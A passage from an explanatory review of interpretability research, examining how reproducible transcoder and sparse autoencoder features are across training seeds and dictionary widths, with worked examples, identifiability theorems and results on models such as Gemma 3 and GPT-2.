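To find out which features reappear, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them with the MLP's neurons. The comparison takes some care because a neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors, its $W_{\text{gate}}$ row and its $W_{\text{up}}$ row, while a transcoder feature has only one encoder vector.

Suppose the gate row is (1, 0) and the up row is (0, 1). On the input (3, 3), both dot products are 3 and the neuron's activation is about 9. On (3, −3), the activation is about −9, so the neuron adds the opposite vector to the output. On (−3, 3), the gate is nearly closed, so the activation is small. The neuron therefore responds strongly to two patterns, gate plus up and gate minus up, with opposite effects.

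The same directions come out of the general formula. When the gate's dot product $g$ is large and positive, the activation is roughly $g$ times the up row's dot product $u$. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of input raises it fastest, is

$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,W_{\text{gate}} + g\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

If $u$ and $g$ are about equal, the input direction that most increases the neuron's activation is gate plus up. If $u$ is about $-g$, the activation is negative, and the input direction that makes it more negative is gate minus up. So each neuron gives two candidate features. One has gate plus up as its encoder and the neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$ as its decoder. The other has gate minus up as its encoder and the negative of that column as its decoder. The 10,240 neurons in a Gemma 3 4B layer give 20,480 candidates.

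Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The encoder match matters for how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires. They tested this in one of Google's transcoders, on features whose decoders had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a neuron's. They scored the prediction by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token where the feature fires above one where it does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC was about 0.66 for features with an encoder cosine between 0.5 and 0.7, but 0.98 for those between 0.7 and 0.85. Neuron features are still usually more selective than their neurons, and the median one fires about a third as often as its neuron.

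The counts from the seed test can now be divided into neuron features and other features. The brackets give the percentage of each group that is shared.

| Width | Neuron features | Shared neuron features | Other shared features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32k | 8,100 | 7,600 (94%) | 2,200 (9%) |
| 65k | 10,200 | 9,600 (94%) | 3,400 (6%) |
| 128k | 11,800 | 11,100 (94%) | 5,400 (5%) |
| 256k | 14,200 | 12,600 (89%) | 7,800 (3%) |
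| 1M | 11,500 | 10,500 (91%) | 11,500 (1%) |

Neuron features nearly always reappear with a different seed, while other features seldom do. The definition of a neuron feature doesn't guarantee this, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same neuron, and otherwise point in unrelated directions, have a cosine of only 0.49 with each other. Most neuron features must therefore have a cosine well above 0.7 with their neuron. Features from different runs can align with the same neuron because the MLP doesn't change between runs.

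Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening a transcoder does not uncover many new stable features, and note that the number of shared features at the largest width, 22,000, is close to the number of signed neurons, 20,480. This looks like a coincidence, because fewer than half of the 22,000 are neuron features. Between the smallest and largest widths, the shared neuron features increased by 2,900 and the other shared features by 9,300. These other features are a tiny part of a million-feature dictionary, but their number grew with each increase in width and had not levelled off.

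SAEs trained with the same recipe agree even less across seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and 262,144 features each on the output of the same MLP. Only 4.8% of the features were shared, compared with 7.8% for transcoders of that width. An SAE's encoder reads the MLP's output, so they compared both its encoder and its decoder with the neuron's output column, and lowered the threshold for a neuron feature to 0.5. By this definition, 83% of neuron features were shared, but only 1.2% of other features. The low overlap between their transcoders therefore doesn't come from the transcoder's training target. Paulo and Belrose's much higher figures for SAEs, 42% and 30%, come from narrower dictionaries, other models and far longer training.

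Layer 22 also has many neuron features. In the sparser of Google's transcoders for this model, neuron features make up 53% of active features in the second half of the layers but 22% in the first half. If the pattern at layer 22 holds elsewhere, TopK transcoders on early layers would share even fewer features across seeds, since they would have fewer neuron features to share. Shabalin and Piotrowski's seed test does not cover those layers.

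### Do the other features describe what the MLP computes?

A feature that doesn't reappear in another run could still describe the MLP correctly. Features from two runs might capture different parts of the computation, or describe the same part in different ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for evidence of this in the MLP's Jacobian.

The Jacobian of a layer at a given input is a table of the rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. Comparing Jacobians is stricter than comparing outputs, because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. For example, a staircase with small steps stays close to a ramp, even though each step is flat.

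For a transcoder the Jacobian is simple. As long as a small change of input does not switch any feature on or off, each active feature $f$ contributes the product of its decoder vector $d_f$ and its encoder vector $e_f$:

$$J_{\text{transcoder}}(x)=\sum_{f\ \text{active on}\ x} d_f\,e_f^{\top}.$$

Because this is a sum over features, one can compute it for only some of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared such sums with the MLP's Jacobian by flattening the matrices into vectors and taking their cosine similarity. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. The results were similar in the late layers of all six Google transcoders they examined, which covered three sizes of Gemma 3.

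A transcoder cannot get a perfect score of 1 here, because a few dozen active features can change the output in only a few dozen independent directions, while the MLP's output has 2,560 dimensions. A fairer standard is the score of the MLP's strongest neurons, keeping only as many as the transcoder has active features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers and achieved most of the maximum score possible with that number of components.

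The test does not automatically penalise a feature that combines several neurons, even though the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum of contributions from neurons. If an MLP has two equally active neurons, with perpendicular input vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ and perpendicular output vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, all of length one, its Jacobian is $d_1e_1^{\top}+d_2e_2^{\top}$. A feature that copies the first neuron has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with this Jacobian. A feature that merges the two, with decoder $d_1+d_2$ and encoder $e_1+e_2$, also has a cosine of 0.71. If the other features were mostly clean combinations of neurons that fire together, they should have scored better than 0.05.

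The features may still be useful in another way despite the low score. A Jacobian measures the effect of very small changes, whereas circuit analysis often removes a feature entirely, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how the transcoders respond to that. They did compare sparse replacements for the MLPs, and found that keeping only the strongest neurons and correcting their output with a trained linear map preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns apparently improves reconstruction but has little effect on the model's predictions.

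### JumpReLU transcoders share features that are not neurons

In a second set of runs, many of the reproducible features were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a different codebase to train pairs of JumpReLU transcoders on the same layer, with about 30 features active per token. At a width of 262,144, about 67,000 features were shared and only 13,000 were neuron features. Even if every neuron feature was shared, about 54,000 of the shared features were not neuron features. They leave explaining this group to future work.

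The JumpReLU activation function may not be the main reason for the better agreement, because TopK transcoders were also trained in the second codebase. The table compares the three kinds of run at the same width. A feature counts as live if it fired at least once in a sample of roughly 200,000 tokens, so some rare features may count as dead.

| Recipe, at 262,144 features | Live features | Neuron features | Shared features | Shared, as part of live features |
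|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK, first codebase | 259,000 | 14,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| TopK, second codebase | 83,000 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 34% |
| JumpReLU, second codebase | 202,000 | 13,000 | 67,000 | 33% |

The number of neuron features hardly varies. In the second codebase, about a third of the live features are shared whichever method enforces sparsity, although the JumpReLU transcoders have far more live features. But the shared fraction differs by a factor of four between the two TopK recipes. The codebases use different learning rates, and at this width the second codebase's encoder vectors start out several times shorter. Either difference might affect agreement, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

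The JumpReLU result also makes the Jacobian test harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski separated neuron features from the rest only in Google's transcoders, which also use JumpReLU. If those transcoders resemble the JumpReLU pairs in the seed test, many of their non-neuron features would reappear with a new seed, even though these features contribute almost nothing to matching the MLP's slopes. Two runs can produce the same feature because it captures a regularity in the data that helps reconstruction, even if it isn't a step in the MLP's computation. Scoring the shared non-neuron features of a JumpReLU pair on their own would test this directly, but Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report that score.

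### How much is left over from the random start?

In the first codebase, training moves neuron features much further than the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the starting weights of TopK transcoders with 262,144 features and compared each encoder vector before and after training. Neuron features ended up roughly perpendicular to their starting directions. For the other features, the median cosine with the starting direction was 0.48, with values spread almost evenly over the whole range and many above 0.8. Neuron features fire more often and so get more training, but this does not fully explain the difference.

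Some of the disagreement between seeds could therefore be random noise that training has not yet removed. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose two runs learn the same direction $t$ for a feature, but each encoder keeps a cosine of $c$ with its own random start, $a$ in one run and $b$ in the other. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so for vectors of length one

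$$e_A = c\,a+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,t,\qquad e_B = c\,b+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,t,\qquad \cos(e_A,e_B)\approx 1-c^2.$$

At the median $c$ of 0.48, the two encoders would have a cosine of 0.77, which is still above the threshold. They would fall below it only if $c$ exceeded about 0.55, as it does for somewhat less than half of the non-neuron features if the values are evenly spread. But at this width, 97% of non-neuron features have no match. Leftover noise in the encoders can explain perhaps half of those failures, so the learned parts of many features must differ too.

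The random start might also influence which pattern a feature learns, especially when training is short. These transcoders trained for 15,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, or about 490 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for their Pythia SAEs. Short training affects wide transcoders most, because a feature in a TopK transcoder learns mainly from tokens on which it is active. With 64 features active per token, 490 million tokens provide an average of 960,000 activations per feature in a dictionary of 32,768, but only 30,000 in a dictionary of a million. The decline in agreement with width therefore partly reflects the difference between well-trained and barely trained features.

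More training would probably raise the overlap, as it did for SAEs, but the number of training tokens alone cannot explain the low figure, because the JumpReLU transcoders trained on fewer tokens (400 million) and agreed better. In one JumpReLU run, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors at the same length as in the first codebase and saved them for comparison. Most live features turned far from their initial direction, whether or not they were neuron features, while dead features showed all degrees of change.

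With only two seeds per setting, the test cannot distinguish features that reappear in every run from those that reappear in only some. Unmatched features in the two runs might also span the same region of the MLP's output space, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable SAE features. Matching individual features would miss this overlap.

### A second seed test, on a smaller model

Transcoders on a much smaller model appear to agree better across seeds. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK transcoders with different seeds on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study mainly about splitting up a model's weights. For each feature, they found the highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other run, and they reported the average over all features for each kind of transcoder.

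| Transcoder | Training target | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---:|
| One per layer | The MLP's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer | The outputs of the MLPs | 0.61 |
| One per layer | The model's final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer | The model's final predictions | 0.35 |

An average best cosine of 0.81 means that at least 35% of features have a best cosine above 0.7, because if a fraction $f$ do, the average cannot be higher than $f+0.7(1-f)$. The true fraction could be much higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski's narrowest transcoders shared 30% of their features under a rule that checks both encoder and decoder. Bushnaq and colleagues do not give the dictionary width for their seed comparison, so it gives little evidence about whether the difference comes from the smaller model, a narrower dictionary or the looser measure.

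Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it has several decoder vectors. With either training target, the cross-layer version's features agreed less between seeds. This lower agreement matters because researchers often trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, but the result comes from one very small model.

The training target made an even larger difference. Transcoders that only had to preserve the model's final predictions agreed about half as well as those that imitated each MLP, which fits what Braun and colleagues found for SAEs. Bushnaq and colleagues show that such transcoders can learn to compensate for one another's mistakes, presumably in many possible ways, instead of learning each MLP's own function. Some of their transcoders, trained with correct inputs at every layer, raised the model's prediction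 loss by as little as 0.18 when they replaced all four MLPs, but by about 3 when each received inputs that contained the errors of earlier ones. Others, trained with those errors present, did badly on correct inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement between seeds matters. A network may allow many decompositions that describe its computation equally well, so two runs could disagree and both be right. They would rather have a method that represents the mechanism correctly than one that always gives the same answer. That preference is reasonable for a single circuit on a single model, but it makes a comparison between two circuits harder to defend, because two equally valid descriptions of an unchanged mechanism could look like a change in it.

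### What transcoders find that single neurons miss

Keeping only neuron features would make transcoders more reproducible, but it would also remove some of the reason for training them. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for features that detect particular pairs of words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 1,500 pairs, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron whose activations best identified the pair. The text that most strongly activated each one contained the right pair for 75.6% of the features from Google's transcoders and for none of the neurons.

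Eight neurons together carried enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish text containing a pair from text containing only one of its two words, with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every layer tested. The transcoder gathered this signal into one feature, but how often it succeeded depended on how it was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, the features of an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the check for only 2.6% of pairs, compared with 21.7% for a variant that also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to work on their own.

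In a second example, Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how Gemma 3 4B predicts "red" as the translation of the Russian word "красное". Three neurons in layer 22, the layer used in the seed test, were involved, and none represented red alone. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". An older TopK transcoder had two features that fired most strongly on the token "red" and did not closely match any one neuron. The decoder of one feature had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, and adding three more neurons raised it to 0.85. This feature looks like a combination of a few neurons that cancels some of their unrelated meanings.

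When the same prompt was traced with one of Google's transcoders, the only features that appeared at that layer were neuron features related to the three neurons, including one that still responded to both "red" and "transparent". The choice of transcoder alone therefore determined whether the circuit for the same prediction on the same model had clean "red" nodes or a mixed one. The two transcoders were trained with different recipes, and neither the "red" features nor the word-pair features have been tested across seeds.

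## Why can the same activations yield different dictionaries?

Two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries for two reasons. First, training may stop at a suboptimal solution that depends on the initial weights. Better optimization would help with this problem. Second, several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well, so even perfect optimization would not determine which one a run finds.

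### Training can stop at a poor solution

A loss function is convex if it is shaped like a single bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest value. SAE and transcoder losses are not convex, because the network multiplies the decoder vectors by activations that depend on the encoder, and because features switch on and off as the encoder changes. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats both networks as versions of one problem and studies an approximation of the loss that is accurate for very sparse data. This approximation is convex in the decoder if the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder if the decoder and the pattern of active features are fixed. Training changes the encoder and decoder at the same time, so neither guarantee covers it.

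They give a small example of how training can get stuck in a poor solution. Suppose the activations contain two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur on the same token, and an SAE has two features, of which only the stronger may fire. The best solution uses one SAE feature for each true feature and has no error. In another solution, the first SAE feature has the encoder vector (1, 1) and the decoder vector (0.5, 0.5), so it fires for both true features, while the second never fires. The SAE then reconstructs every token's activation as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Moving the decoder vector towards (1, 0) would reduce the error on one kind of token as fast as it increased it on the other, so the gradient is zero. The dead feature gets no gradient either, so a training run that reaches this solution stays there.

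Many training recipes revive dead features, which removes this trap. If a merged feature survives, a seed comparison may not reveal it, because its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the two true features, just above the usual threshold for a match. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as an orphan when compared with a run that learned them separately.

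### When do the data determine the dictionary?

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it apart from the order and scale of its features, so different training runs should agree on it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) distinguishes this agreement from recovery of the concepts that generated the data. Agreement is necessary for all the runs to have recovered those concepts, but it is not sufficient, because the runs could all make the same mistake.

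Sparsity makes identifiability possible. If the same two true features can occur together, an SAE with encoder vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and decoder vectors (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3) reconstructs every non-negative combination of them exactly, although none of these four vectors points along a true feature. However, both SAE features fire even on a token that contains only one true feature, so a rule that allowed only one active feature on such tokens would exclude this solution.

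Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply a general theorem of this kind to TopK SAEs in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They adapt it from Hillar and Sommer (2011), *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* The theorem assumes that every activation vector is an exact combination of at most $k$ features, and that no two different combinations of this size give the same vector. If two did, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ decoder vectors that adds up to zero. Any $2k$ decoder vectors must therefore be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two dictionaries both meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a dataset with enough different combinations of features, they must be the same up to order and scale.

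For a dictionary of $F$ features, the number of combinations that the theorem asks for is

$$k\binom{F}{k}^2.$$

With 16 features and three active at a time, this number of samples is 940,800. With 16,384 features and 64 active, as in the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, it is about $10^{363}$, while those SAEs were trained on a billion tokens. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 vectors from a toy problem of the smaller size, and the learned features had an average absolute cosine of 0.97 with the true ones. Standard ReLU SAEs reached only 0.63, which is hardly better than chance, since by a rough estimate two random sets of 16 vectors in eight dimensions would score about 0.6. On GPT-2, however, standard ReLU SAEs agree more between seeds than TopK SAEs do.

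Real SAEs do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their features do not combine to give the activations exactly. The independence condition is hard to check, because finding the smallest linearly dependent group of decoder vectors is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). Nobody can observe whether a model's true features occur in enough combinations. In *Position* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues wrote that TopK training directly optimizes for the theorem's conditions. The more cautious 2026 version treats agreement between real SAEs as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

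Other proofs make assumptions that are easier to compare with real text. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE recovers the true features uniquely when these are so rare that almost no token contains more than one. SAEs on language models usually have dozens active. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several true features per token. They assume that the activations are exact combinations with non-negative weights, and they add four conditions:

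- Each token contains only a few true features, however many exist in total.
- A feature is reasonably strong, on average, on the tokens where it is present.
- The features point in nearly perpendicular directions.
- No feature is present on more than a small share of another feature's tokens. With $n$ true features, this share must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Any other dictionary that fits the data and meets these conditions has nearly the same directions, but it may split a feature into several, so even this theorem does not determine the number of features.

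Language most obviously breaks the limit on co-occurrence. For 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.8%, but a feature for names in general would be present on nearly all the tokens where a feature for Polish surnames is present. Unrelated features can exceed the limit too, since a feature that is present on a random 2% of tokens is also present on about 2% of every other feature's tokens. In a simulation with 256 true features, where $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 6.25%, the share recovered by Chen and colleagues' training method dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that value. These limits apply to one proof and one method, so a dictionary might still be unique beyond them.

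### Many dictionaries for one plane

Uniqueness fails more clearly when features outnumber the dimensions they occupy. Suppose dictionary A has three decoder vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and dictionary B has the same three vectors turned by 60 degrees:

$$a_1=(1,0),\quad a_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad a_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),$$

$$b_1=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad b_2=(-1,0),\quad b_3=\big(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

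Either dictionary can produce any vector in the plane with at most two active features and no negative activations. For example, $a_1=b_1+b_3$ and $b_1=a_1+a_2$. The cosines of $a_1$ with the features of B are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. Every other feature also has a highest cosine of 0.5 with the opposite dictionary, so at a threshold of 0.7 every feature in both dictionaries is an orphan. A score based on absolute cosines, like the one Song and colleagues use, would give a perfect match, because $b_2$ is the exact opposite of $a_1$. The uniqueness theorem does not apply, since three vectors in a plane are never linearly independent.

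Which dictionary is better depends on where the activations lie. If they spread evenly around the plane, A and B are equally good. If they cluster along the directions of A, the L1 penalty is lower for A, because the vector (1, 0) requires a total activation of 1 in A and 2 in B. A TopK rule with $k=2$ does not distinguish between the two dictionaries. This may be one reason ReLU SAEs agreed better between seeds on GPT-2, although the comparison of sparsity methods did not test this explanation.

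The same ambiguity can arise in a transcoder wherever the MLP acts almost linearly on a plane, because rotating the encoder and decoder vectors together then has little effect on the output. A neuron removes this freedom because it switches on along one direction, and features rotated away from that direction would predict its output less well. This could explain why transcoder features that copy neurons reappear so reliably.

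Even a fixed decoder can leave the feature activations undetermined. If one dictionary contained all six vectors above, one encoder could represent (1, 0) by firing $a_1$ alone and another by firing $b_1$ and $b_3$. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but fires different features on some inputs. Two runs could therefore match perfectly by decoder cosine and still give different circuits for the same prompt. To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues require that the features active on any two tokens, taken together, be close to perpendicular. Earlier work they cite found many pairs of nearly opposite features in trained SAEs, which can violate this requirement.

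### Do unstable features share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in their GPT-2 SAEs by measuring how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. If $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the singular values of a set of decoder vectors, which measure its extent along its main perpendicular directions, the effective rank of the set is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

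A set of vectors that extends equally in ten directions has an effective rank of 10, and one that extends unevenly in those directions has a lower effective rank. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, so their effective rank can be at most 768. In samples of equal size, stable features had an effective rank of about 620 and unstable features about 500. Features that reappeared in at most 1% of runs had an effective rank of about 450.

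Unstable features thus occupy fewer dimensions, but 450 to 500 out of 768 is still a large subspace. They might lie in many small subspaces that together cover most of the space, but this can't be determined from the effective rank of the whole set.

Unstable features occupy a similar space from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for the unstable features of another almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder vectors in one run worked about equally well on the next, though it was far from perfect on either.

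These results rule out noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, but not noise that follows the overall shape of the activations. If each run drew its unstable features at random from the same distribution, and that distribution favored some directions, the features' main directions would still agree across runs.

To test whether a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds found the eighty almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The subspaces the SAEs learned for the plane's features were still more similar to one another than expected by chance.

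Crowding features into a plane was therefore enough to make them unstable, but rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the instability. Two random directions in a plane match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, about a quarter of the time. If one run had learned twenty features spread around the plane, nearly every in-plane feature from another run would have had a match. Many of the learned features must have bunched together or included directions from outside the plane. In larger subspaces, rotation alone could leave many features without a match, because the chance that two random directions match falls to 15% in three dimensions and below 1% in ten.

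The synthetic data still contained information about the individual features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took the activation vectors on which exactly one unstable feature fired, subtracted the contributions of the other active features and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own decoder vectors were. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, so it can diagnose the problem but not fix it. When the researchers fixed the decoder at the cluster centres and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore did not favour the true features over the ones the SAE had learned.

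### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curved, low-dimensional structure, called a manifold, instead of in separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows this at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. The representations of the days form a loop. Moving the model's activations from the average position for one value towards that for a neighbouring one, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changes its predictions smoothly.

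An SAE could represent such a curve with a small group of features that are active along its whole length, or it could tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two. The SAEs needed many more features than a curve has dimensions to reconstruct it well, and the stretches that these features covered overlapped. Some of the features for years fired on a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

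Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains some of the disagreement between runs, since many tilings can describe the same curve. This is plausible, but their main experiments compare SAE types, not seeds. A small shift of the tiles also wouldn't produce orphans. If seven decoder vectors are spaced evenly around a loop in a plane and all rotated by half a step, each still has a cosine of 0.90 with the nearest original vector, so all seven would count as shared. Tiling lowers the overlap only when there are few tiles, the curve bends through many dimensions, or the two runs divide the curve in different ways, such as by final digit in one and by decade in the other.

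### Is there a true list of features?

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a universal list. If no true list exists, dictionaries should still disagree somewhat however long they are trained, and they should perform equally well. On GPT-2, the share of unstable features did level off above zero with longer training, but the same plateau could appear if runs get stuck in poor solutions that more data does not help them leave.

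Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a suitable architecture and careful training can make features largely reproducible. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average absolute cosine of about 0.80 between matched features of different runs. If a true list of features exists and training misses part of it, features with more training examples should match better across runs. The average cosine was 0.51 for the 127 rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the 33 most common. But the same pattern could arise without a true list, because rare features affect the reconstruction error so little that minimizing it barely constrains their directions.

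Runs can also disagree when a true list of features exists. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data that had 80 true ones. The learned features had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but only 0.77 with those of another run. Each SAE had more features than it needed, so different runs could learn different good matches for the same true feature.

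Bhalla and colleagues argue that the basic unit is often a geometric object, such as a curve or the subspace around it. If so, individual features should vary between runs while the spaces they span stay the same. Replacing one run's features for a subspace with another run's should also leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The GPT-2 results support the first prediction, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not test the second. However, about half of the GPT-2 features were stable as individual directions, so subspaces may be the right unit for some parts of a model and single directions for others.

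The synthetic plane shows why it is hard to decide between these views. That data had a true list of features, and different runs agreed on the subspace even though the SAEs missed part of the list. So we can't tell from a shared subspace in GPT-2 whether the model has a definite set of features there that the SAEs failed to separate, or no such set.

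## What happens to the features when the dictionary is made larger?

Wider SAEs add features, but they also divide some old features into narrower ones, combine others, and stop some general features from firing on inputs they used to cover. If narrow SAEs only lacked features, widening them should add the missing ones and leave the old ones unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from SAEs, and much less is known about transcoders.

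### Splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Leask and colleagues recount that one of the paper's SAEs had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three features, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode plain (ASCII) text. Such splitting can be informative, since the single feature did not show that the model distinguishes encoded text from other base64.

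This example suggests that each broad feature splits into narrower ones when the dictionary is made larger. Leask and colleagues found that wider SAEs also learn some features that don't derive from any feature in the narrower SAE, and some that derive from several.

### New features and reworked ones

Leask and colleagues trained eight ReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. To compare two of them, they used a method called stitching: they took a feature from the wider SAE, added its output to the narrower SAE's reconstruction, and checked whether the error went down. If $r$ is the error that the narrower SAE leaves on a token, and the new feature has activation $a$ and a decoder vector $d$ of length one, the squared error becomes

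$$\|r-a\,d\|^2=\|r\|^2-2a\,(r\cdot d)+a^2.$$

Adding the feature reduces the reconstruction error only if $r\cdot d$ is greater than $a/2$, meaning the narrower SAE missed more than half of what the feature adds. If the narrower SAE already represents the same information, $r\cdot d$ is close to zero, and the stitched SAE includes that information twice.

When Leask and colleagues stitched features from the SAE of width 1,536 into the one of width 768, a feature's best decoder cosine with the narrower SAE's features predicted well whether adding it would reduce the error. Features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and features above 0.7 tended to increase it. The researchers call the first group novel features and the second group reconstruction features, because the second group reworks information that the narrower SAE already had. Of the 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were novel. Between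 SAEs of equal width, only about 6% of features fall below 0.7, so a change of seed alone can't explain the 43%.

One novel feature in the wider SAE responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the narrower SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature fired than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

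If the wider SAE kept exactly one counterpart of each of the 768 old features and added new ones, its other 768 features, or 50%, would be novel. The observed share was lower, at 43%. The remaining 879 features each had a close relative among the old 768, so at least 111 of them must share their closest relative with another feature, as would happen if some old features had split.

Adding all the novel features to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrower SAE's original error, so the novel features account for a little over half of the improvement. The rest comes from replacing old features with their reworked versions. To make these replacements, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features whose cosine similarity was above 0.7 and swapped each connected group as a whole. On average, the swaps also reduced the number of active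 features.

The cosine similarity that separates new features from repeated ones is different in other models. It was 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs of widths 16,384 and 32,768 on Gemma 2 2B. A feature of the wider SAE whose closest match in the narrower one has a cosine similarity of 0.5 therefore mostly repeats what the narrower SAE represents, although it would count as an orphan at the usual threshold of 0.7. In Gemma, the share of orphans at that threshold overstates how much new information the wider SAE adds.

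### Features that combine other features

Some of the reworked features had high cosine similarity with several features of the narrower SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and would activate two of them for a blue square. A wider SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, and would represent the same information with only one active feature.

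An L1 penalty favours this combination even if colour and shape are unrelated. Suppose the vectors for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length one. To represent a blue square, two separate features must each fire with activation 1, for a total of 2. The sum of the vectors has length $\sqrt2$, so a combined feature with a decoder vector of length one needs an activation of only about 1.41. TopK has no such penalty, but the combined feature leaves one of the $k$ places free for another feature.

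To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the GPT-2 SAE of width 49,152. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder vector. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

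The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's decoder vector with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This suggests that many features of a wide SAE are combinations of features that a narrow SAE learns separately.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, and a circuit about Einstein would need that part. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task. In their tests of how well single features detect known concepts, the best width depended on the dataset.

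### Directions that persist across widths

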